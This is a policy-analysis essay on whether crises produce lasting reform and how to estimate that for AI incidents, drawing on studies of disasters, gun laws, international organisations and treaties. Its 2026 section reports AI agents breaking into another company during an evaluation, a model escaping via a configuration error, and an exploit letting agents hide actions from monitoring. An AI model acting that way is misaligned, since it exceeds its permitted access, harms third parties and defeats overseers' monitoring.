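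A better test would be to record each government's position at a fixed point, such as six months after the crisis, using only documents from that time. Governments sometimes publicly support a plan that they expect others to reject, so instead of relying on public statements, researchers could look at private instructions to negotiators, draft budgets, or early work on the necessary laws.

Two explanations should be added to the usual list: the legal route a reform takes and how much it demands of governments. The UN created its disaster office by resolution, and the amended Health Regulations took effect without separate ratifications, whereas the terrorism convention depended on parliaments and cabinets that had other worries. After both the hijackings and Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to a limited duty and then rejected or delayed a heavier one. Since both duties followed the same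 crisis in each case, the difference cannot be due to the kind of disaster or how frightening it was.

The same pattern might hold for AI. After an accident, governments could agree fairly soon to report serious incidents to one another but remain unwilling to accept binding limits on their own developers. Two crises are weak evidence for that prediction, and states do sometimes accept binding limits, as they did in the chemical weapons treaty after more than a decade of negotiation.

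## How often reform follows a crisis, lasts and works

Researchers have compiled large sets of cases on natural disasters, mass shootings, international organisations and treaties to find out how often reform succeeds. None of these sets concerns AI, and each covers only part of the sequence from crisis to reform that lasts and works.

### Natural disasters in 85 countries

For a long time, the belief that disasters lead to reform rested on studies of one or a few cases. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested it across 85 countries.

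They measured reform using scores from the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 UN-coordinated agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities, from early-warning systems to public education, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015 and counted a positive result as improved policy.

They also compared each country's recent disasters with its own past:

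relative severity = average in 2007–2011 / average in 1980–2011

A ratio above 1 means the recent period was worse than usual for that country. The researchers calculated the ratio separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, using baselines of 10, 20 and 40 years. Uppsala University's press release about the study, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, mentions 10,976 disasters between 1970 and 2011, but most of these only established what was normal for each country. The test compares only 85 countries.

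Of those countries, 63 (74%) reported improvement, 6 reported no change and 17 reported a decline. (The published counts add up to 86, a discrepancy too small to matter.) But countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others. The association was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, and it remained so when Nohrstedt and colleagues allowed for income, type of disaster and starting score. One of the partial exceptions was that preparedness improved more after periods of heavy economic loss, although this depended on the baseline.

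The 74% figure shows how easily someone who studied only the hardest-hit countries could give disasters too much credit for reform. Many of those countries improved their policies after floods and earthquakes, but countries that had milder years improved about as much. All of them had a UN framework that asked them to improve and to report regularly on their progress, which may explain some of the improvement.

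### What the disaster study could have missed

Governments scored themselves, and nobody outside verified the scores. The UN did not reward or punish them for the results, which reduces the temptation to exaggerate. But a disaster can expose weaknesses that officials had overlooked. If they then gave themselves a lower score while passing new laws, the study would record a decline. The researchers checked the scores against academic literature for only two countries, Swaziland and Chile, which had reported the largest improvements. Each had filed just two of the four possible reports.

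The short window could also cause the study to miss the fastest and slowest reforms. If a flood in 2007 led to a new law in 2008, the law might already have raised the country's score for 2007–2011, which would reduce the improvement the researchers measured afterwards. A law that took ten years to pass would come too late to count.

Some of the periods that count as severe were also fairly mild in absolute terms. Australia scored 2.94, almost three times its usual level, with 21 deaths from storms and floods, while Canada scored 0.41 with 15 deaths. Neither country changed its policies much. Few people would expect a national government to rebuild its institutions after 21 deaths over several years, so Australia's case is weak evidence of what happens after a catastrophe.

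The 2011 earthquake and tsunami raised Japan's economic losses to 3.4 times their usual level, yet Japan reported no change in policy. Chile also had a severe earthquake and reported the second-largest improvement of any country. But Nohrstedt, quoted by Uppsala University, points out that the Fukushima accident changed Japan's energy policy, which the Hyogo scores did not cover. A researcher who looks for reform in only one area of policy may miss reform in another.

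Given these problems, the study is good evidence against a general rule that worse disasters bring more reform, but weaker evidence about whether one national catastrophe can lead to a particular law.

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why the response varies by comparing the politics of several types of disaster in the United States. Organised scientists and engineers wanted better preparation for earthquakes and could use each new earthquake to argue for it. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress gave more attention to relief than to prevention. Nohrstedt and colleagues, by contrast, found that the type of disaster made little difference across 85 countries. Both findings could be right, since a hazard that has well-organised experts in one country may have none in another.

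### Reform in quiet periods

The disaster study compares more disaster with less disaster, so it does not really compare crises with quiet periods. Nohrstedt and colleagues left out nine countries, including Finland and Sweden, that had Hyogo scores but no recorded disaster between 2007 and 2011. The remaining countries had all had at least one event, and a flood that affected 100 people was enough to count.

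*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) comes much closer to the right comparison. It covers 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014, counting only those that killed at least four people, at least three of them neither relatives nor partners of the killer, and had no link to gangs, drugs or other crime. It also covers the 20,409 firearm bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

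Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. If legislators everywhere introduce more bills in a certain year, the comparison removes that increase. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected number of bills) = state's usual level + national level that year + state's trend + β × (shooting in the previous year) + other factors

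The coefficient β measures the effect of a shooting, after allowing for everything else in the equation. The estimated effect is 15% more bills, or 2.4 more in an average state.

The same estimate implies that for every 115 bills introduced in the year after a mass shooting, legislators would have introduced about 100 anyway. Crediting the shooting with all 115 would exaggerate its effect more than sevenfold.

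This estimate deserves more confidence than most in this field because the timing of mass shootings is close to random. Luca and colleagues checked whether another factor was driving both shootings and laws. Of the 32 variables they tried, only unemployment predicted shootings, and they controlled for it. They also ran the analysis 1,000 times with invented shootings to check that the method did not often find false effects.

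The gun study and the disaster study found different effects of severity. Each additional death in a mass shooting led to about 2.3% more bills, while deadlier disasters brought no extra improvement in policy. One reason may be that a shooting is a single event with a clear date, whereas the disaster study combined several years of droughts, storms and epidemics. A bill is also much easier to produce than a working policy.

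Publicity seems to matter a great deal. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths, but Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting has the same effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though they warn that this figure is imprecise. An extra hour of gun-related coverage on the evening news was associated with 13% more bills, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and of the death toll are hard to separate.

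### Reforms that go the other way

About one in six firearm bills became law. The number of new laws rose by about 9% after a mass shooting, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

In the year after a mass shooting, the number of laws that *loosened* gun restrictions rose by 115% where Republicans controlled the legislature. Florida, for example, allowed teachers to carry guns in schools a year after the Parkland high school shooting, on the argument that armed staff could stop an attacker. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect of mass shootings on laws that tightened restrictions, whichever party was in control. The one sign of tightening came after shootings that killed at least ten people, but the data included only 11 cases of a state in the year after such a shooting.

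One possible reason is that supporters of gun rights were better organised. Luca and colleagues cite research estimating that gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. This fits Birkland's account of earthquakes, in which a crisis helps whoever is ready to use it. The balance may have shifted since then. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects better-organised gun-control campaigners to promote specific policies whenever the issue is in the news.

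Luca and colleagues hired people who were not told what the study was about to read summaries and decide whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions. Two people read each summary, and they agreed only 52% of the time. The findings about direction use only the laws that both readers placed in the same direction, which were 37% of the total. The study also counted each law once, however much it changed, and did not track whether the laws lasted. It leaves out national responses because its model compares states with one another, and a new federal law affects them all.

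The gun study shows that counting new laws can be a misleading way to measure reform. A researcher who counted every new law would record Florida's law as a success for crisis-driven reform, although many people who called for action after the shooting wanted the opposite. After an AI accident, legislators might restrict developers, but they might also fund a national programme to build AI faster. The rate of reform after past crises helps predict what would follow an AI accident only if it is clear which of these kinds of response were counted as reform.

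### How long organisations last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) disputes the common scholarly belief that international organisations rarely close. Her data cover 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, because members dissolved them, their founding treaties expired or a war broke them up. In an older dataset, from the Correlates of War project, 178 of 528 organisations (34%) had ceased to exist.

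Neither percentage is the chance of surviving for ten years, because the organisations differ greatly in age and older ones have had more time to fail. If every organisation had a 1% chance of closing each year, about 90% (0.99¹⁰) would still exist after ten years. After 50 years about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) would still exist, so about 39% would have closed. A death rate of 39% over a long period is therefore compatible with nine in ten organisations lasting ten years. In reality the risk varies with an organisation's age and with events such as world wars, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also used survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long things last when some have not yet ended.

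She found that organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. She also found that states often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one, so some of the organisations that closed may simply have been replaced.

Major international organisations also close at a considerably lower rate than minor ones, according to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, which identifies only 21 major organisations that have closed since 1815. An AI agency planned to be as important as the IAEA might still face the risks of a minor organisation in its first years, because organisations usually need time to become important and many of those that fail early never do.

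Crises also end institutions. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up study with data from 1815 to 2016, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that external shocks were a leading reason that international organisations ended. Counting only the organisations founded after a crisis leaves out those that the same crisis destroyed. For example, the United Nations was founded after the Second World War, but the war also brought an end to the League of Nations.

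Many organisations survive in name only. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, used a new measure of activity to classify international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies", which continue to exist but do little. The survival rate is therefore about 90% if zombies are counted as survivors and 52% if they are not.

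Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their staff had the freedom to make policy and if they could attract talented people. The same features might help an AI agency, which would have to compete with technology companies for experts. However, her sample contains only economic organisations, and arms control or safety agencies could do better or worse. Some organisations also take on new missions after the original one has lapsed, so the fact that an organisation is active does not show that the reform its founders wanted has lasted.

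National agencies are not permanent either. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, the political scientist David Lewis found that politicians had closed many of the US government agencies created after the Second World War, and that an agency was more likely to be closed when its opponents came to power. As with international bodies, closure does not always mean failure. The agency that regulated American aviation before 1958 disappeared when Congress gave its work to a stronger one, the FAA.

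### Whether treaties work

The largest study of effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries, and found 224. They pooled the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis to produce an overall estimate.

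Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some seemed to do harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for breaking them.

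Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, where a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This appears to conflict with Wasil and colleagues' conclusion that verification is essential. But much of the evidence comes from fields such as human rights, where a government can be embarrassed and still carry on as before. Inspectors who find hidden uranium may have more influence, because rival states have a strong interest in responding.

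There are several reasons to read the headline result cautiously:

- **Few treaties.** Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the team had analysed 53 treaties. More than 250,000 exist, and nobody picked the 53 at random. Scholars had already chosen to study them, probably in part because data were available.
- **Missing evidence.** A result that is not statistically significant may mean that a treaty did nothing or that the studies were too weak to detect what it did. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge both possibilities, which makes the claim that treaties "mostly failed" stronger than the evidence.
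- **Outcomes.** The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, names outcomes such as health, economic growth and trade. An arms treaty could remove a class of missiles without changing any of these.
- **Units.** To combine very different outcomes, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives Z = 2, while the same effect with a standard error of 2 gives Z = 1. A pooled Z can indicate whether treaties tend to have an effect, but not how much safer anyone became.

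The studies that the team combined have their own problems, because countries do not join treaties at random. Chilton and Posner (2018) argue that improvements in human rights that scholars have credited to treaties may reflect long-term trends. The same difficulty arises with the 74% of countries that improved their disaster policies. If Chilton and Posner are right, some of the favourable results overstate what the treaties achieved.

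Von Stein's point was that treaties attract states already inclined to obey them. Scholars also disagree about how much this selection distorts these estimates. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her, accepts that the problem is real but rejects her conclusion. It argues that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them afterwards, and that her statistical method relies on strong assumptions. It calculates that selection explains little of the difference between her results and earlier, more favourable ones. The exchange concerned one kind of treaty commitment, so it does not settle how much selection affects the others.

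Selection is a particular problem for the finding on enforcement. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to obey, in which case the penalties would be correlated with good results without causing them. Penalties can also prevent a treaty's adoption, as may have happened with the hijacking sanctions of 1973. Poirier and Hoffman advise that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The advice is reasonable for negotiators who can get enforcement, but a campaigner for an AI treaty also has to consider how many governments would refuse to sign because of it.

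Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signature, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier suggested to Nautilus that negotiations might matter more than later enforcement because they bring governments together and attract news coverage. If so, even a treaty that never takes effect could do some good. But governments might also sign when they have already decided to change, and a study that starts at entry into force will miss any earlier improvement.

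### Stages that do not add up to a forecast

The table matches each body of work to the stage of the reform sequence it measures.

| Study | Stage measured | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nohrstedt and colleagues | Crisis to reported policy change | 85 countries | 74% improved, but not because of more or worse disasters |
| Birkland | Crisis to political attention and legislation | Types of disaster in the United States | Organised experts help |
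| Luca and colleagues | Crisis to proposal and adoption | 169 mass shootings in US states | 15% more bills; more loosening laws under Republicans |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Survival | 561 international organisations | 39% had closed by 2015 |
| Gray | Survival and continued activity | International economic organisations since 1950 | 52% functioning, 38% zombies, 10% dead |
| Lewis | Survival | US government agencies | Closure is common |
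| Hoffman and colleagues | Effect | 224 studies, 82 of them pooled | Intended effects mainly in trade and finance |

None of these studies estimates how likely a technological near-miss is to lead to lasting reform. Mass shootings were counted only if people died, and most of the disasters only if they harmed people or led to an emergency declaration or an appeal for aid. The studies of organisations and treaties start with institutions that already exist, whether or not a crisis came before them.

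The formula for the reform sequence works only if each rate comes from cases that passed the stage before. Multiplying the share of countries that improved their policies (74%) by the share of international organisations that survived (61%) gives 45%, but this is not a meaningful success rate, because the two rates describe different kinds of cases.

Even rates from a single set of reforms can mislead, because features that help a reform last may make it less effective. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that large and varied organisations survive better. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties negotiated among many countries tend to have smaller effects, perhaps because governments weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The findings suggest a trade-off, although a negotiating forum is not the same as an organisation's membership.

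In a hypothetical set of 100 reforms, 50 are weak, and all of these last but achieve nothing. The other 50 are strong and reduce the danger while they operate, but only ten of them last. Thus 60% of the reforms last and 50% reduce the danger. Multiplying these gives 30%, but only 10% do both. If instead all the strong reforms lasted and all the weak ones collapsed, multiplying 50% by 50% would give 25%, but the true share would be 50%.

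## Estimating whether a new crisis will lead to lasting reform

Since no published study gives the chance that an AI incident will lead to lasting reform, anyone who needs that number has to build it from comparable crises, in five steps:

1. Define the crisis and the reform.
2. List every comparable crisis before looking at what followed.
3. Code the furthest stage that each response reached.
4. Calculate the base rate.
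5. Adjust it for the features of the new case.

The order matters because someone who knows the outcomes will be tempted to drop failures that now look hopeless. The numbers in the worked example below are invented.

### From a list to a base rate

The definition of a crisis must not depend on its consequences. For example, "an accident in a new industry that reached national front pages within a week" is acceptable, but "an accident that led to a public inquiry" is not.

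Reform needs an equally strict definition, such as a binding national or international rule that is still enforced ten years later. A looser definition can greatly raise the estimated rate of reform. In the disaster study by Nohrstedt and colleagues, for example, 74% of countries reported some improvement in policy, however bad their recent disasters had been.

Say a researcher starts with well-known histories and lists 20 crises, 3 of which ended in lasting reform. The raw rate is 15%. For a forecast, a common formula is:

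P(lasting reform after the next crisis) = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. With three successes in 20 cases, it gives 4/22, or about 18%. It has the advantage of never returning 0% or 100%. With no successes in 20 cases, it would give 1/22, or about 5%, which is more sensible than calling reform impossible.

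The researcher then goes through old newspapers month by month and finds 20 more crises that fit the definition. None led to lasting reform, which is partly why the histories left them out. The estimate falls to 4/42, or about 10%. The 95% range was 5% to 36% with 20 cases and is now 3% to 20%. It allows for chance, but not for crises that the newspapers also left unreported.

A uniform prior starts rather high, since it puts the chance of reform at one half before any evidence. Someone who started from a guess of 10% and gave it the weight of ten cases would get (3 + 1) / (40 + 10), or 8%. The choice of prior matters less as the number of cases grows.

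Coding the stages makes the list more useful. The 40 crises might divide like this:

| Furthest stage reached | Number of crises |
|---|---|
| Crisis only | 16 |
| Formal proposal | 12 |
| Adoption | 4 |
| Operation, but for less than ten years | 5 |
| Survival for ten years | 3 |

Of the 24 crises followed by a formal proposal, 3 (13%) ended in lasting reform. Of the 12 in which a reform was adopted, 3 (25%) did. A forecaster should therefore raise the original 10% estimate when a legislature passes a bill. None of these figures measures whether the reforms worked.

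### Adjusting for the new case

The new crisis may have a feature that was more common among the successes. Its likelihood ratio gives the size of the adjustment:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies those odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or 25%. If the researcher had stopped at the first 20 crises, the same feature would have raised the estimate from 18% to 40%, so leaving out the forgotten failures still makes the estimate too high after the adjustment.

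The ratio has to come from the same list, and with only three successes it will be unreliable. Suppose the feature is an early admission of fault by the company responsible, present in 2 of the 3 successes and 8 of the 37 failures. The ratio of those two rates is about 3.1. If one of the two admissions among the successes turns out to have come months later, the ratio drops to 1.5.

Features also overlap. Two independent features, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the estimate from 10% to 50%. But if the two are a high death toll and heavy news coverage, the deaths largely cause the coverage, and counting both in full exaggerates the evidence. If heavy coverage occurred always and only when the death toll was high, it would add nothing, and the estimate would stay at the 25% given by the death toll alone.

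### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a researcher treats as comparable. Suppose that one government could make the reform alone in 15 of the 40 crises, that rival states had to agree in the other 25, and that all three successes were among the 15.

| Reference class | Estimate | With a feature whose likelihood ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 crises | 10% | 24% |
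| One government could act alone (15) | 24% | 48% |
| Rival states had to agree (25) | 4% | 10% |

(The top row ends at 24% instead of 25% because it starts from exactly 4/42.) Changing the reference class from rival states to single governments multiplies the odds by eight, while the feature only triples them. The estimate for a treaty with the helpful feature is 10%, well below the 24% for a national law without it.

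It is rarely obvious which class a real case belongs to. An attack by AI agents on another company could count as a cyberattack, an accident in a young industry, a near-miss or a security problem between rival powers. "Attacks by AI agents" would fit best, but no such attack is ten years old. With no cases to count, the formula gives one half, which comes entirely from the prior.

No calculation can settle which reference class is right. Choosing the class before counting helps, as does reporting results for two or three classes. Dividing cases by who has to agree seems defensible, because the support of the main powers matched the outcomes best in the comparison of hijacking, weapons and health treaties. But a researcher who chooses a class on that basis can't then adjust the estimate for the same factor.

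### What COVID-19 can show

People who write about AI warning shots seldom count anything. They usually argue from one or two memorable crises.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), based his argument on COVID-19. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of ever more capable general AI. In early 2021 he had advised others worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or lethal to study them.

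Soares argued that a ban should have been easy because governments often pay for the work themselves and very few researchers want to do it. Yet governments were nowhere near a global ban, even after the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people. Since they had failed at this easier task, he concluded that they would also fail with AI, which has far stronger economic interests behind it and a more abstract case for expecting a catastrophe.

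This inference holds only if both tasks can be ranked on the same scale of difficulty. In the comments on Soares's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a government can be good at something hard and bad at something easier. He thought this might leave about a 10% hope of sensible action on AI, and noted that COVID-19 is just one example. Another commenter suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Someone replied that both superpowers wanted to stop proliferation and could put pressure on smaller states.

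One commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's summary that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. If Soares is right that few people want gain-of-function research, the difficulty of banning it counts against that rule. This makes his example more troubling for AI governance, since a great many people want advanced AI.

How much one failure should change an estimate depends on how many cases someone already has. Someone with no other cases, using the uniform prior, would go from 50% to 33%. Someone who already had the invented list of 40 would go from 4/42 to 4/43, a drop of about a fifth of a percentage point. Counting one more failure adds very little, so Soares's argument has to rest on the comparison of difficulty.

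COVID-19 is also hard to code as a failure. It was one if the reform in question is a ban on gain-of-function research, but the amended health regulations are in force and the Pandemic Agreement is still undecided. The ban is also an odd test because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to prompt a ban. That is a good argument for a ban, but it doesn't explain what governments do when they know the cause of a crisis, as they might after a serious AI incident.

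According to the same page, the issue has become more political since the pandemic, which may have made a ban harder to get. If so, a crisis can lower the chance of reform as well as raise it.

### Companies instead of governments

Two other commenters on Soares's essay, the AI researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, had never placed their main hope in governments. Hubinger thought a warning shot might change companies that already took the risk seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected a warning shot to lead to more work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

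Thomas Larsen roughly estimated an 80% chance that a warning shot would lead people to put more resources into alignment and be more cautious about making AI more capable. If they did, he gave a 70% chance that this would be enough. Together, these estimates imply a 56% chance that the response to a warning shot would be enough, but he put the chance of a warning shot happening at all below 10%.

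Eli Lifland, another commenter, was much less hopeful about what would follow:

| Step | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People concerned about AI risk have a good plan ready | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get it carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between disaster and a good future | 5% |
| All four | 0.66% |

Once a warning shot has happened, Lifland's last three steps imply a chance of about 0.9%, compared with Larsen's 56%. Part of the gap arises because Lifland assumed disaster was otherwise certain, while Larsen's figure includes worlds that might have turned out well anyway. Still, a sixtyfold difference between two people discussing the same essay shows how loosely constrained these guesses were. Both called their numbers quick, and neither started from a count of past crises.

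### Sputnik, September 11 and Iraq

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* takes the hopeful view that warning shots change institutions and have done so "over and over again throughout history". Its leading example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. This example counts as a success by the ten-year test because Congress created NASA in 1958 and the agency still operates.

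Sputnik is good evidence that a shock can create an institution, but rather poor evidence that the institution will restrain anything. The launch hurt nobody, and the United States responded by trying to build better rockets than the Soviet Union. The AI equivalent might be a Chinese breakthrough that leads Washington to spend more on AI and regulate it less.

People on several sides cite the attacks of September 11, 2001 in their arguments. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s, and the United States invaded Iraq within two years of the attacks, even though Iraq had no part in them. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as a precedent for using an event to bring about a large response that is only loosely related to it. It suggests that a minor disaster caused by a fairly simple AI could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready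 to use the opportunity.

The Iraq War also supports the worry that a crisis will bring a harmful response. The government went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have, and it ran the occupation badly. Fear had strengthened one faction among several, and its plan was poor. After an AI disaster, the best-placed faction might want to restrict dangerous research, but it might as easily want to put the army in charge of that research.

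September 11 also led to an ordinary lasting reform. Within ten weeks Congress had created the Transportation Security Administration, which still screens passengers at American airports. A writer can therefore cite the same crisis as a successful reform, an opportunity that a prepared faction used, or a disastrous overreaction, depending on which response the writer picks. Estimating how much a prepared faction matters also requires studying crises in which such a faction failed. After the anthrax letters of 2001, for example, supporters of a nearly finished protocol on biological weapons still could not rescue it.

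*Will there be warning shots?* argues that any survivable AI disaster will probably involve a weaker system, because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, companies could say that the problem was the wrong people having AI, and that they needed to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

### Features of a useful warning shot

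*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) proposes criteria that could serve as features in step five. Besides being likely and arriving early enough, the event should be:

- visceral, so that people notice and feel it
- sudden, because people get used to gradual change
- unexpected, so that it changes what they believe
- attributable to AI in the public's eyes
- a cause of hostility to AI development, not of enthusiasm for it

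A legitimate policy with well-placed supporters should also be available. The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response.

Its cyberattack examples show why the criteria are plausible. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which drew little lasting attention outside the security field. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment and never reached the pipeline's controls. But the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

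This is evidence about attention, which is only the first step toward reform. A forecaster would still need a likelihood ratio for each criterion, which requires checking how many crises that did not lead to lasting reform were also sudden and visceral.

Hostility may be the hardest criterion to meet. After a cyberattack carried out with AI, companies can argue that defenders need better AI, as Anthropic did when it disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its Claude model. According to the post, the response to a pandemic would be much the same. Each response would be a kind of reform, but it would speed up development of the technology that caused the crisis.

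### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

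Whether these count as one crisis or many depends on the definition, which should be the same one used for the older cases on the list. On the criteria above, the July attack scores well for suddenness, and for attribution because OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role. It scores badly for visceral impact because nobody lost power, queued for fuel or died. A reference class of fatal accidents would therefore exclude it.

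OpenAI acted first, much as Hubinger had hoped. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. It paused again after the September escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

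During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the internet, which the company says it fixed. The pause has ended, but the tighter controls might prove a lasting reform. Outsiders could not confirm all of these controls. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and they said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

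**The White House accord.** On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An executive order issued the same day tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order places no duties on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The firm adds that voluntary commitments can shape what courts and customers later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

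Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines of 31 December for having an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

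The accord has therefore been adopted and is only starting to operate. One of its aims, to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, matches the July attack closely enough to suggest a connection. But nobody can enforce the accord, so it does not meet the strict definition of reform used in the worked example.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, shortly after the attack. The bill covers risk transparency, audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The same two members had already published a draft AI bill in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so the attack may have helped the legislation along but cannot be the reason they started.

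In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a stronger draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the chance to act before the November elections "essentially shut".

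Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The poll question doesn't separate fear of AI from anger about data centres, which voters also restricted through more than 40 ballot measures. Voters' concern therefore shouldn't all be attributed to the July attack.

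The election may already have affected the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill is still at the proposal stage, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the old Congress ends in early January.

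States were already considering many AI bills before July. The CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. That rate covers AI bills of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to the chances of a strict safety law passing.

Three states reached three different results in the first half of 2026:

- Utah's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.
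- Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May with a version based on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that this removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).
- Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto.

Colorado's case shows the risk of coding a law as a success on the day it is signed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may now move faster than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November.

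The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

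When the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent disclosed this in an interview, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included it. Not all of this was new. Officials of the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

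| Response | Under way before July 2026? | Stage in early December 2026 |
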